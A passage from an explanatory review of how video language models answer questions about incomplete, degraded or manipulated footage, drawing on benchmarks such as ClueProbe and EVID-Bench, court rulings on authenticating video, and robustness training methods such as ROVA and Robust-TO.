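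Zhang and colleagues conclude that models perceive the evidence but misjudge whether it is sufficient. To check perception, they removed the video. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 83–98% to 24–42%, and on guessable questions the share of responses with content that fitted the clue fell from 76.8% to 47.6%. The models must therefore take in much of what the videos show.

For judgement, Zhang and colleagues measure how much the type of response $R$ reveals about the label $L$:

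$$\text{ES} = 100 \cdot \frac{I(L;R)}{H(L)}.$$

Here $H(L)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the response is known, and $I(L;R)$ is how much of that uncertainty is removed by knowing the response type. A score of 100 means the label can always be inferred from the response type, and 0 means the response type gives no information about the label. A model that answered every answerable question and refused all the others would score 61.6. No model scored above 18.2 under the plain prompt, and the highest score under the three-way prompt was 44.9, by GPT-6.1 Terra.

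The best support for the diagnosis is that refusals rose so much when only the prompt changed. The videos were the same, so better perception can't explain the increase. Fine-tuning also supports it, since one model learned to guess appropriately while its vision encoder stayed unchanged.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) also supports part of the diagnosis, using an independent test. The researchers simulated pairs of physics clips in which one clip shows the outcome and the other hides it behind a wall or ends too early. They trained linear probes to tell the two kinds apart from the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, which is also in ClueProbe. The probes were tested on a different kind of missing information from the one they were trained on, and they scored from 0.57 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. The scores changed little when the researchers used only clips on which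 the model had wrongly given a definite answer.

Pramono and colleagues then strengthened this internal signal while the model answered questions about clips that did show the outcome. Refusals rose from 11% to 54% under a prompt that allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% under the ordinary prompt. The signal can therefore cause refusals, but in this model it has little effect unless the prompt allows them.

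Other results complicate the diagnosis. The plain prompt asks for a brief, direct answer, which discourages words such as "probably", so some of the overconfidence under that prompt comes from following instructions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-VL-8B rarely guessed even when the prompt invited it to. The perception checks show that models take in what is visible, but noticing that something is missing may be a separate ability. Pramono and colleagues examined cases where six models answered although the outcome was hidden, and found that 87% to 99% of the responses described things that weren't in the video. A model that reports a ball landing behind a wall may have invented that detail to justify its answer, or it may have misread the clip, which would be a failure of perception.

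Zhang and colleagues also overstate their findings when they write that models lack a graded sense of whether evidence is sufficient. Under the three-way prompt, all ten models refused answerable questions least, guessable ones more and unanswerable ones most. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rates were 2.7%, 51.3% and 86.8%. Its refusals track the amount of evidence, but it seldom responds to guessable questions with a guess. The results better support the claim that models often fail to convey how much evidence they have than the claim that they can't judge it.

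### What to count as correct

When the evidence is partial, the best response is a hedged guess that names a visible clue. The table applies ClueProbe's approach to three versions of the shop clip.

| Footage | Correct | Record separately | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bottle visibly goes into the bag | "Yes" | "Probably", or a refusal | "No" |
| Ten-second gap, with the bottle in his hand before it | "Probably, because his hands are empty afterwards" | A flat "yes", or a refusal | A flat "no" |
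| Box over the bag and hands throughout | "The video doesn't show this" | A guess based on what people usually do | A flat "yes" or "no" |

The responses in the third column shouldn't receive full credit, but how much harm they do depends on the use. A manager deciding whether to accuse someone of theft would be better off with a refusal than an unsupported "yes". Someone deciding which hour of footage to search next would prefer the guess. Before the test, the tester should decide how harmful each response would be for the intended use, and have people who don't know the original answers label the altered clips.

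A guess can be hard to distinguish from an unsupported answer. ClueProbe requires a visible fact, not just what is typical, to narrow the answer to a few candidates. It labels "For how long will the wearer boil these greens?" unanswerable because nothing in the clip indicates a time, though a cook might object that the greens themselves narrow it to a few minutes. Testers who use a different rule should state it.

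A good refusal also identifies what is missing. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), annotators marked the frames that show why a question can't be answered, such as those in which something blocks the object. A tester could use such frames to check whether the system gives the actual reason, such as a box covering a bag, or just repeats a stock sentence.

For a single score that always refusing can't raise, Pramono and colleagues use

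$$\text{PECS} = \text{Acc} \times \max(0,\ \text{AbsRec} - \text{FalseAbs}),$$

where Acc is accuracy on answerable clips, AbsRec is the share of unanswerable clips refused, and FalseAbs is the share of answerable clips refused. Always refusing and never refusing both score zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.199 under the ordinary prompt and 0.564 when told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The formula has no place for hedged guesses, so a test with partial evidence needs to report those as well.

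Users also need to know how far to trust each type of response. Under ClueProbe's three-way prompt, 92.3% of GPT-6.1 Terra's definite answers had correct content, compared with 65.5% of its guesses, and 85.1% of its refusals were on unanswerable questions. These percentages depend on the mix of questions. In *RevisitQA* (2026), where 26.2% of the questions lacked sufficient evidence, only 44.3% of the median model's refusals were on those questions. In a shop whose cameras usually capture the whole event, a larger share of refusals would be unnecessary than ClueProbe suggests, even if the model behaved the same way on each type of question.

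## Comparing benchmark alterations with real manipulation of recorded evidence

If the man in the shop clip could reach the recorder, he would delete the two seconds in which the bottle goes into his bag, rather than blur the picture or reverse its frames. Someone who wanted to accuse him falsely might use AI to add a bottle to a bag that had stayed empty. Each would choose the edit for its effect on the answer to one question, whereas most benchmark alterations make the same kind of change to every video.

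### How people manipulate recordings

Selective cutting changes the meaning of a recording by removing footage, while every remaining frame is genuine. In July 2010 the publisher Andrew Breitbart posted an excerpt from a speech in which Shirley Sherrod, an official at the US Department of Agriculture, described giving a white farmer less help than she could have. She lost her job the same day. The full recording showed that she later helped him and was telling the story as a lesson against prejudice, and the department apologised. A model asked whether she had described treating the farmer unfairly could correctly answer yes from either version, but only the full speech shows what she meant by the story.

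Splicing joins footage from different places, and AI editing changes what genuine footage shows. Some TikTok users have combined the two. Dupré (2026), in *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage*, describes clips in which police officers appear to kiss and grope people they are arresting. The original footage shows real arrests, apparently filmed for reality television. The users placed each altered clip before a longer video of the arrest, probably to keep people watching to the end. Some disclosed that they had used AI.

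They seem to have wanted attention rather than to deceive a court. But such a file would contain a few invented seconds followed by genuine footage of the same people in the same place. If a user asked whether the officer had kissed the woman, a system that read the footage correctly would make a false statement about a real person.

Unedited video can mislead if it is described falsely. In May 2025 US President Donald Trump showed South Africa's president a video of a road lined with white crosses and said they marked the graves of murdered white farmers. The crosses were real, but protesters had put them up in 2020 as a temporary memorial after the killing of a farming couple. A model could describe the road accurately and still be unable to tell from the picture whether anyone was buried there.

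Some fake videos are not based on an original recording. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs submitted a video that purported to show a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski concluded that it was a deepfake, a synthetic video made to look like a recording of a real person, and dismissed the case in September 2025. She had noticed the witness's flat voice and repeated facial expressions, which a better fake might not have had.

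An openly artificial video can also be unreliable evidence. According to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, relatives of Christopher Pelkey played a generated video in which his likeness spoke of forgiveness at the sentencing of the man who had shot him. The Arizona Court of Appeals later ordered a new sentencing because the video was unreliable and presented his sister's ideas as his own statements. Tampering detection would not have addressed the court's objection, since nobody had passed the video off as a recording.

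Visible flaws are becoming a less reliable sign of manipulation. Hany Farid, a professor who develops methods for detecting deepfakes, said in July 2026 that deepfakes now evade tools he built (Iowa Public Radio, *He's trained in spotting deepfakes*, 2026).

### What the nearest operators leave out

The table pairs each act with the closest alteration in the benchmarks described so far. Metadata is the information stored with a file, such as the recording time and device.

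| What people do | Nearest benchmark alteration | What the alteration lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cut out the decisive moment | MVTamperBench drops one second at the midpoint | A moment chosen for its effect on the question, and sound that runs smoothly over the cut |
| Splice in other footage | MVTamperBench swaps in a second from an unrelated video | Footage that fits the scene, with matching light and sound |
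| Rearrange events | INFACT shuffles or reverses the frames | A new order that tells a believable story |
| Add a false caption or context | INFACT and *VisualTrust* overlay false statements | A source that viewers trust, and claims that the picture can't contradict |
| Alter real footage with AI | RO-Bench uses text-driven editing | Intent to mislead viewers about a real person, and matching metadata |
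| Generate a whole video | INFACT includes generated scenes that break the laws of physics | An event that looks plausible |
| Attack the system itself | INFACT adds adversarial noise computed on a fixed set of encoders | Repeated attempts on the target until its answer changes |

Intent matters to a test because it determines which part of the video changes. Suppose a tester removes ten seconds from a random point in the 60-second shop clip. The cut can start anywhere in the first 50 seconds. If the two-second event is not near either end of the clip, the cut removes all of it only by starting within one particular eight-second window, so the chance is

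$$p = \frac{10-2}{60-10} = 0.16.$$

A model that answered "no" whenever the whole event was missing would make that mistake on 16% of the randomly cut clips, but on every clip from which a thief deliberately removed the event. The random test could therefore make the model look fairly safe against the kind of edit it handles worst.

Skilled editing also removes clues that a file has been altered. A black rectangle or a second of upside-down footage shows that something is wrong, but a cut between camera angles with continuous speech looks like ordinary editing. A forger with access to the same model can test each draft of a fake on it and revise until the model accepts it, whereas INFACT's operators don't adapt to a model's answers.

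Yang and colleagues write that INFACT's compression "simulates platform-specific re-encoding artifacts" and that its three evidence corruption operators "simulate untrusted conditioning", meaning input that a model has no reason to trust. A high Resist Rate is therefore evidence of robustness under simulated conditions. Some models swapped ranks between simulated and real weather in GRAPE-Bench, which is a reason to check before extending such a result to real footage.

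Controlled alterations still have advantages over real fakes, most importantly a known answer. A tester who adds noise to a clip still has the original, so they can check that the correct answer hasn't changed and run a paired test on the two versions. With an altered video from the internet, the original may be missing, and nobody may know what the camera recorded.

A tester can also apply exactly the same operator, such as a blur, to thousands of videos and use it again to test next year's models. The tester can strengthen the blur slightly to see when answers start to fail, which is hard to do with an editor's deceptive cut.

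Real fakes also tend to change several things at once. The TikTok arrest videos combine an AI edit, a splice and sometimes a written disclaimer, and the platform may have compressed the files again. If a model gave a wrong answer about one of them, a tester would have to rebuild the video one change at a time to find the cause. Benchmark operators make this unnecessary because they apply each change separately.

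### Finding the original footage

In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made realistic video manipulations for which they knew the correct answers. Their benchmark, EVID-Bench, contains 222 manipulated videos on six topics, one of which covers dashcam, surveillance and disaster footage. A system has to find related videos on the open web, compare them with the manipulated one and explain what is false.

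The researchers swapped faces with the program FaceFusion and generated objects and whole stretches of video with the model Seedance 2.0. Nine professional editors made the other manipulations by cutting and rearranging genuine footage. Three computer scientists then checked each video for visible faults.

In the last step, Yu and colleagues gave each video to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 without web search. They kept an AI-generated manipulation only if both models failed to identify it, and an edited video only if both accepted its false story. They revised or discarded the rest. This is closer than anything in INFACT to what a forger does when testing drafts on the target system.

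#### Why the video alone may not be enough

Yu and colleagues argue that such manipulations cannot be reliably verified from the video alone. The argument is strongest for selective cutting. If someone removes the start of a fight and leaves only the retaliation, the remaining frames are identical to those of an unedited recording that started late. Analyzing the frames cannot recover the missing start, although analyzing the file may reveal a trace of the cut.

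Whether a face swap or generated object can be detected depends on the quality of the fake and of the detector. Two general-purpose models missed these manipulations, but a specialised forensic tool might find statistical traces in the pixels. The filter also selected videos whose manipulations were hard to detect, so the benchmark can't show how often real manipulations are equally hard to detect.

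#### How the search works

The test system begins with evenly spaced frames from the suspect video. The model lists the people, places and events in them, looks for breaks between scenes, and estimates which parts are genuine. It then writes a search query from those parts only, because a query based on the video's apparent story could return more copies of the false story.

When the search returns a candidate video, the model compares a few of its frames with frames from the video being checked to see whether they show related events. If they do, it compares a larger set and lists the differences. It then judges whether these differences explain the manipulation. If not, it searches again, up to a set number of rounds.

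Suppose a news clip shows a protester throwing a bottle at police for no apparent reason. The model might search for the street and date and find a longer recording in which an officer pushes the protester first. Comparing the two would show what the editor removed and how the cut changed the story.

#### What the models found

Each video has three to five annotated points that a full explanation should include. Three language models judge by majority vote whether a system has found each point. All three are also among the nine models under test, which could bias the judging towards some answers, though no single judge can decide a result alone.

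GPT-5.5 did best, finding 61.4% of the points and every point in 43.2% of the videos. Claude Opus 4.6 found 58.3% of the points, Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.9% and GPT-5.4-mini, the weakest, 47.0%. Newer generations have since replaced all of these models. The averages combine very different results:

| Manipulation | What changes | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI generation** | | | |
| Identity swap | A person has someone else's face | 11.1% | 30.6% |
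| Synthetic insertion | A generated stretch appears within real footage | 16.7% | 13.9% |
| Object manipulation | An object appears, disappears or changes | 13.9% | 9.7% |
| **Editing one video** | | | |
| Selective omission | Important footage is missing | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| Causal inversion | Cause and effect swap places | 55.3% | 52.1% |
| Manipulative montage | New order and pace give a false impression | 74.0% | 66.0% |
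| **Combining several videos** | | | |
| Narrative fabrication | Unrelated clips tell an invented story | 82.2% | 71.0% |
| Magnitude manipulation | Other footage makes an event look larger or smaller | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| Contextual fabrication | Real footage appears with a false time, place or attribution | 88.5% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.5 found about 14% of the points in the AI-generated group, 68% in the group edited from one video, and 89% in the group that combined several. No model found more than about 18% in the AI-generated group. Yu and colleagues report that models often mistook generated content for ordinary splicing, searched for irrelevant details, or stopped before they had a full explanation.

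The filter may account for part of the gap. An AI-generated manipulation entered the benchmark only if two strong models had failed to identify it, while an edited video entered if they had merely accepted its story. A model can easily accept a false story when nothing suggests it might be false, but the test system's prompt includes a warning not to take the video at face value. Some of the success on edited videos could therefore come from that warning instead of web search. Running the same prompt without web access would separate the two effects.

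Causal inversion was the hardest of the six kinds of editing for all nine models. This fits the results from INFACT and from Sethuraman and colleagues, in which models used the order of events poorly even when they did not need to search.

EVID-Bench contains no unaltered videos, and its main score counts only the true points that a system finds, so a system that flagged every video as manipulated would score no lower for doing so. For a shop manager whose recordings are mostly genuine, the rate of false flags would matter at least as much as the number of true points found.

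The benchmark also does not measure whether a system keeps or changes its answer to an ordinary question. A tester could add such questions to the same videos, with one answer key for what the edited clip shows and another for what actually happened. A model that correctly answered according to the edited clip and then explained why the answer for the real event differed would be more useful than one that could do only one or the other.

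Web search would also be little help with the shop clip, because nobody has posted another version of it. A system could use the same method to compare the clip with the full recording on the shop's recorder or with footage from a second camera, but someone would have to obtain those files.

### How courts decide whether to admit a video

A party that wants to use a video as evidence in court must first authenticate it by offering enough proof that the video is what the party says it is. If the judge admits it, the other side can still argue that it deserves little weight. In 2026, the highest courts of two states reached different results on videos whose full history nobody could establish.

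#### *Matter of M.S.*: recordings excluded

Erie County, New York, accused a mother of failing to protect her 14-year-old daughter from sexual abuse by the mother's partner. The county's only evidence of the abuse was three videos. FBI agents had found them in 2022 on the computer of a man who said he had hacked into home security cameras and saved parts of what he saw in 2019. Neither he nor anyone from the household testified.

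The county relied on an FBI agent, who described how he had found the files, and a state investigator, who said that the living room in the videos matched the one he had visited. The mother had also identified her partner and daughter in still images. The Family Court admitted the videos and found that the mother had abused both her children, and an appeals court agreed.

In February 2026 New York's highest court reversed that decision by four votes to three. In *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, Chief Judge Wilson (2026) applied a test from *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 case about a shop's surveillance tape. Under that test, someone who witnessed the events, or who operated, installed or maintained the camera, can confirm that the video is accurate. An expert or another witness can instead establish that it truly represents what was in front of the camera.

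In *Patterson*, the shop's owner gave police the tape two weeks after a robbery, and an officer confirmed that it showed the layout of the shop. The court found this insufficient. Wilson wrote that the foundation for the Erie County videos was weaker because a hacker had held them for about two and a half years. They were also excerpts from a longer feed that nobody had recovered, and the hacker had not explained how he chose them or what he left out.

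The FBI agent said he noticed no signs of tampering, but the county had not asked whether he had looked for any, used a forensic tool or had training in the subject. The matching living room did not authenticate the videos either, because a fake can start from real footage of a room and change only what the people in it do. The county had the burden of authenticating the videos and had not met it. Wilson added that the decision did not mean the videos were false.

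In a dissent that two other judges joined, Judge Troutman argued that the surrounding evidence was ample. The cameras in the living room had the right angle, and the furniture and several objects matched. The mother and her partner had not claimed at the original hearing that the videos were deepfakes. Troutman also asked where child protection agencies would find experts to rule out such claims, and how the agencies would pay them.

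Judge Singas went further in a second dissent. Police had found some of the objects in a locked bedroom without a camera, so a forger would have had little chance to learn of them. In one video, the partner asked the girl about an injection, and the county later proved that she had received two vaccinations shortly before the date on the video. Singas also argued that nobody could have fabricated such videos convincingly by 2022. Wilson replied that tools for altering faces had been widely available since 2017, and that the likelihood of alteration did not matter because the county had to establish reliability.

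The dissents give strong evidence that nobody invented the events, but this evidence is less useful for ruling out selective cutting, which needs no advanced technology. The case against the mother depended on what she knew or should have known, and in one video she leaves the room a few minutes before the abuse. The missing hours of footage might have helped or harmed her case, but they matter much less to the question of what her partner did.

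A Mondaq commentary for trial lawyers argues that the majority raised the standard because of deepfakes while presenting its decision as an ordinary application of *Patterson*. The majority denied changing the test, but a New York party whose recording has an unusual chain of custody (the record of who has held a file and when) now has good reason to find a witness who can testify about the recording itself.

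#### *State v. Amyda*: a video admitted

*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an October 2026 decision in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the use of a video in a criminal case. A woman had received a recording of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, clothing and body, and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the device that made the recording or established the file's digital history.

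The defendant argued that authentication required a witness to the events or someone who could explain how the recording was made. The court disagreed because Iowa's rules allow circumstantial evidence, including a recording's distinctive features, and it found the woman's detailed testimony was enough. The defence also objected that the video was a copy and that modern AI can produce convincing fakes. The court held that the defence had not raised a genuine question about authenticity because it had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The decision was unanimous, according to the law firm Nyemaster Goode.

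| | *Matter of M.S.* | *State v. Amyda* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the file | A hacker's computer | A message to the victim |
| Recording device | Police seized the partner's cameras and computers, but the county offered no evidence from them | Police did not recover it |
| Main link to real people and places | An investigator's visit and the mother's identifications from stills | The victim's own testimony |
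| Specific evidence of alteration | None | None |
| Decision | Excluded, 4 to 3 | Admitted, unanimously |

The woman's testimony in Iowa linked the video to a real room and real people much more strongly than an investigator's visit could. But she had been asleep, so she couldn't confirm the events it showed. A New York court applying *Matter of M.S.* might therefore have excluded the same video.

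The two courts also treated a mere possibility of fakery differently. A November 2025 working draft of a US federal rule, quoted in Singas's dissent, is closer to Iowa's approach. Under the draft, a party alleging that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence to support that finding. If it does, the other party must show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The mother in New York had offered no such evidence, so an AI-based challenge would probably have failed at the first step. Even under the draft, it would have remained unclear what the hacker had cut out.

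A standard for admitting videos can be so lax that it lets in fakes, or so strict that it helps people who want to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. A Police1 article for police officers calls the second problem the "liar's dividend" and advises officers to preserve metadata, seek the original device, and record where a file came from and what has happened to it since.

### What a system cannot learn from frames

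A video language model can do some of the New York investigator's work, such as comparing the room in a video with photographs of a house or finding the same lamp in both. It can't establish who installed the camera, who copied the file, or what the camera recorded before and after the excerpt, because the sampled frames usually don't contain that information.

No model, however capable, can distinguish an honest recording that started late from a deceptively cut one if both give it the same frames $x$. Better training can teach the model to mention this uncertainty.

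The probability that a recording is genuine therefore has to come partly from elsewhere:

$$\frac{P(\text{genuine} \mid x)}{P(\text{altered} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{genuine})}{P(x \mid \text{altered})} \times \frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{altered})}.$$

The first ratio on the right measures how much the frames favour a genuine recording. For a well-made fake, it can be close to 1, so examining the frames barely changes the odds. If, for illustration, one clip in 1,000 from a locked recorder is altered, compared with one in five from an anonymous account, the same frames deserve much more trust when they come from the recorder. A model that doesn't know the source can't apply either rate.

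A clock in the picture only partly helps a model detect cuts. If someone cuts two seconds from the shop clip, the clock will advance by five or six seconds between two of the 16 sampled frames instead of the usual three or four. A model that reads the clock could notice the jump, but an editor can redraw the clock like anything else in the frame.

Files carry other information that frame sampling discards. A hash, for example, is a short digital fingerprint computed from a whole file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes it. If police compute the hash when they seize a video and get the same result at trial, they can show the file did not change in between. But a hash computed in 2022 could not have shown whether the Erie County videos were altered during the years they had already spent on the hacker's computer.

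Nobody can examine those videos again, because the Family Court ordered them destroyed in August 2024, a month after the mother asked New York's highest court to hear her appeal.

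## Training and designing systems to give stabler answers

Training can help a model keep its answer when the picture in the shop clip is merely dark, or indicate uncertainty when a box covers the bag. It cannot recover seconds that someone has cut from the clip.

Training usually changes several things at once. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions about rainy streets may get better at handling rain, but also at understanding streets and answering that style of question. To isolate the effect of the rain, researchers need to train a second copy of the model on the same questions with clean video and test both copies on clean and damaged clips.

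### Rewarding the same answer on clean and damaged video

*Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?*, the paper that introduced PVRBench, also proposes a training method called ROVA. ROVA copies a clean clip, adds simulated weather, poor lighting, camera motion or an obstruction to the copy, and shuffles its frames.

The model then judges whether the damaged copy still contains enough information to answer the question. Training skips clips that the model rates as easy with more than 80% confidence. It sets very hard clips aside and returns to them every 50 steps, because a clip that is too hard early on may become useful later. On average, training skipped 6% of clips as too easy and postponed 7% as too hard.

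For the remaining clips, the model writes several answers, with reasoning, for both the clean and the damaged version. GPT-4o compares the two versions' outputs, and each pair receives a reward:

$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{correct}} + 0.7\,s_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

The first term is 1 if the output follows the required layout, the second is 1 if its answer is correct, and each is otherwise 0. The term $s_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, while $s_{\text{reasoning}}$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how well their reasoning agrees. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely.

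The model could learn to repeat a wrong answer, since two matching wrong answers still receive a reward of 0.7. The researchers tried removing the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer on the clean clip, but accuracy on damaged video was 46% instead of 47%.

The table shows accuracy on PVRBench before and after ROVA training.

| Model | Damaged video | Clean video |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied-R (7B) | 42% → 50% | 54% → 55% |
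| InternVL2.5-8B | 31% → 40% | 46% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33% → 47% | 51% → 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 45% → 56% | 57% → 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-13B | 40% → 52% | 53% → 56% |

Accuracy rose by 8 to 14 percentage points on damaged video but by only 1 to 3 points on clean video. Practice with the question format should help on both kinds of video, so most of the gain on damaged video probably comes from handling the damage better.

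The paper also includes the necessary control, a model trained with ordinary GRPO on clean video only. It reports two sets of accuracies for what seem to be the same training runs, since the training times match. Clean-only training reaches 33.0% and ROVA 39.1% in the first set, compared with 45% and 53% in the second. ROVA's advantage is therefore about 6 to 8 points, roughly half of the 14-point gain that the main results show for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training on damaged pairs without selecting clips by difficulty reaches 36.8% in the first set and 48% in the second. The pairs therefore account for more of the advantage than the selection does in the first set, but less in the second.

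Training with ROVA takes about 134 hours on A100 graphics processors, compared with 72 for clean-only training, mainly because the model has to answer each question for two versions of the clip. The trained model takes no more computing time to run than before. The open model Qwen3-13B can replace GPT-4o as the judge with nearly the same result (46.7% against 47.0%).

The same software damaged the training and test footage, so the results could be better than they would be on other footage. To check this, the researchers trained a model on weather and obstructions only. It scored 52.9% under camera motion and 53.6% under poor lighting, while a model trained with random masks of a fixed shape scored 45.4% and 47.1%. The benefit therefore extends to kinds of simulated damage that the model wasn't trained on. The paper doesn't test ROVA on footage recorded in real bad weather.

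#### What shuffled frames may teach

Suppose a training question asks whether the man opened his bag before he picked up the bottle, and the correct answer for the clean clip is "yes". ROVA shuffles the damaged copy, so its frames may no longer show which came first. ROVA still rewards "yes", both for being correct and for matching the answer to the clean clip. On order-dependent questions, the Temporal Sensitivity Score (TSS) counts giving the same answer after shuffling as a fault.

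A model could earn the reward by inferring the original order from clues in the picture, such as whether the man's hand is empty, which would be a useful skill. But it could also earn it by learning to ignore the order of the frames and answer as if events happened in the usual sequence, as the models of Sethuraman and colleagues often did with rearranged cooking videos.

The paper doesn't address this conflict. It reports that shuffling gives a small but consistent gain, and its discussion of limitations covers reward design but not order-dependent questions. The test includes such questions. In VSI-Bench, the indoor collection that supplies part of PVRBench, about 11% of questions ask about the order in which objects appear.

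The problem may be smaller than it looks. The ROVA paper describes a "temporal reward" that grew during training, although its reward formula has no such term. An earlier training method, Video-R1, includes an extra reward for using temporal order, and a similar term in ROVA could offset the effect of shuffling. Testing a model on INFACT's reversed clips before and after ROVA training would show whether its TSS falls.

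### Weighing evidence by the quality of each frame

He, Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding*, took a different approach. Their system, Robust-TO, estimates which frames it can trust and bases its answer mainly on those. It works in four steps:

1. **Scoring frames.** Each frame gets a disturbance score $d$, the average of three measures: blur, brightness that is too high or too low, and a lack of visible edges, which may mean that something is blocking the view.
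2. **Choosing frames.** The system multiplies $1-d$ by how closely the frame matches the question, and keeps the best 4 to 12 frames.
3. **Using tools.** It splits the question into smaller ones and sends them to tools such as an object detector, a tracker or a text reader. The choice depends partly on the damage. In blurred footage, for example, the system prefers a tool that describes the whole frame to an object detector, which needs sharp outlines.
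4. **Weighing results.** Strong evidence determines the answer, moderate evidence counts only if it agrees, and weak evidence is a last resort.

The confidence in each tool's result is

$$c = c_{\text{tool}} \times \rho,$$

where $c_{\text{tool}}$ is the tool's own confidence and $\rho$ is the average of $1-d$ over the worst third of the frames it used. If a text reader is 95% confident about a number plate but its worst frames average only 0.5, the combined confidence is 0.475. That is below the 0.7 needed for strong evidence, so the reading could support an answer but not decide it.

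#### What 54.3% and 56.4% measure

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of 56.4% on clean video and 54.3% on damaged video. Both figures come from the same base model, which the paper calls Qwen3-VL-7B, but they cover different questions. The clean figure covers eight tasks from two benchmarks, UrbanVideo-Bench and VSI-Bench, while the damaged figure covers only the four UrbanVideo-Bench tasks. The system scored 57.3% on those four tasks with clean video, so its accuracy fell by 3.0 points on the same tasks, rather than the 2.1 points between the abstract's two figures.

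The next table compares systems on those four tasks.

| System | Base model | Clean | Damaged | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-TO | Qwen3-VL-7B | 57.3% | 54.3% | 3.0 |
| Video-R1 | Qwen3-VL-7B | 52.0% | 48.5% | 3.5 |
| Robust-TO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.6% | 47.1% | 3.5 |
| Video-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.0% | 38.7% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 44.3% | 38.1% | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | – | 37.4% | 32.2% | 5.2 |

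With the newer base model, Robust-TO leads Video-R1 by 5.3 points on clean video and 5.8 points on damaged video. Damage therefore lowers Robust-TO's accuracy by only half a point less than Video-R1's, which means little because the clean test, with 1,028 questions, has a margin of error of about 3 points. Robust-TO is clearly more accurate, but this comparison gives little evidence that it is more stable.

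An experiment that removed one component at a time gives better evidence. The Qwen2.5 version lost 5.6 points on damaged video without frame selection and 3.6 points with it. However, two of the paper's other component tests need checking. In both, the same version scores about 54% on damaged video, which is higher than its accuracy on clean video and seven points above its score in the main results.

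The commercial models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, and both are several generations behind GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ClueProbe tested. A small open model with tools that beats the older models might not beat a current commercial one.

#### Where frame selection could fail

Each test clip had damage in only 40% to 60% of its frames, at medium severity, so Robust-TO always had some undamaged frames. This is realistic for occasional headlight glare but not for a street filmed entirely in fog. The system also rescales the three quality measures within each video, so the worst frame of a clear clip can get the same score as the worst frame of a foggy one. The scores can therefore help it choose between frames but not reliably detect that the whole recording is poor.

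Selecting sharp frames can also discard the evidence. In the shop clip, the man's hand moves fastest as he puts the bottle into the bag, so those frames may be the most blurred. Robust-TO might then answer from the sharper frames before and after the event.

He, Choi and Yoon trained the system on ordinary video without adding any damage, so it can't simply have learned the patterns of their damage software. Its main drawback is speed. The Qwen2.5 version took about 158 seconds per question, down from 244 without frame selection. That might be acceptable for reviewing a recorded theft, but not for a live warning.

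### Fine-tuning on simulated damage and testing on real footage

ROVA and Robust-TO were tested on simulated damage. GRAPE-Bench let He and colleagues train a model on simulated damage and test it on driving footage from real rain, snow, fog and darkness. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 30,924 questions about their artificially damaged clips. They left the vision encoder unchanged and trained only a small set of weights added to the language model.

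| Training | Accuracy on real footage |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Predict the correct option letter | 81.1% |
| Write brief reasoning, then the answer | 78.1% |
| Reasoning, followed by distillation | 80.4% |

The simplest method, training the model to predict the letter of the correct answer, worked best. It raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points over three runs, more than sampling error would explain. The gain was largest in rain (5.5 points) and smallest in fog (2.8 points), where the model already scored 84% before this training. Accuracy rose on all three levels of question, including the basic ones that matter most to a driver.

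#### Learning from a model that receives the clean clip

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. Here, both start as copies of the model already trained to write reasoning. The student receives the damaged clip and writes an answer. The teacher receives the clean clip and the correct answer, and calculates the probability of each possible next word at every point in the student's text. Training then moves the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's and adds a penalty if the student gives the correct answer a low probability.

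The student model trains on text it generated, including its own mistakes, and receives guidance at every word. In ordinary training on reasoning, He and colleagues suggest, the few words that contain the answer may have too little influence among all the others.

Distillation improved the reasoning model from 78.1% to 80.4%. This gain is less certain than the one from predicting letters because it amounts to about 40 questions between single runs. A teacher that received the clean clip but not the answer did slightly better on real footage, at 80.8%. He and colleagues chose the other teacher because it had scored higher on simulated validation clips. Distillation took about 17.6 hours on H100 processors, roughly twice as long as training the model to predict letters.

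Training a student model to copy a teacher with better information is risky, because the student learns to match the teacher's confidence even when heavy damage completely hides the evidence from the student. ROVA at least checks whether a damaged clip is still answerable before training on it.

#### The missing clean-video control

All the fine-tuned models in the comparison were trained on damaged clips and none on the clean versions of those clips, so the results don't show how much of the 4.4 points comes from learning to handle damage. Some of it could come from training on road scenes or on GRAPE-Bench's style of question, which is similar in the simulated and real sets.

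The speed of learning suggests that practice played some part. On second-level questions, nearly all of the improvement came within the first 3,000 training questions, about a tenth of the total. In that time, a model might learn a question style, but it might also learn to cope with rain. Performance on third-level questions kept improving with more training.

The control would be easy to run, because He and colleagues already have a clean version of every training clip. Testing the trained models on clear driving footage would also help. If training raised accuracy just as much in clear weather, the gain would have little to do with robustness.

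#### Too much training on simulated damage

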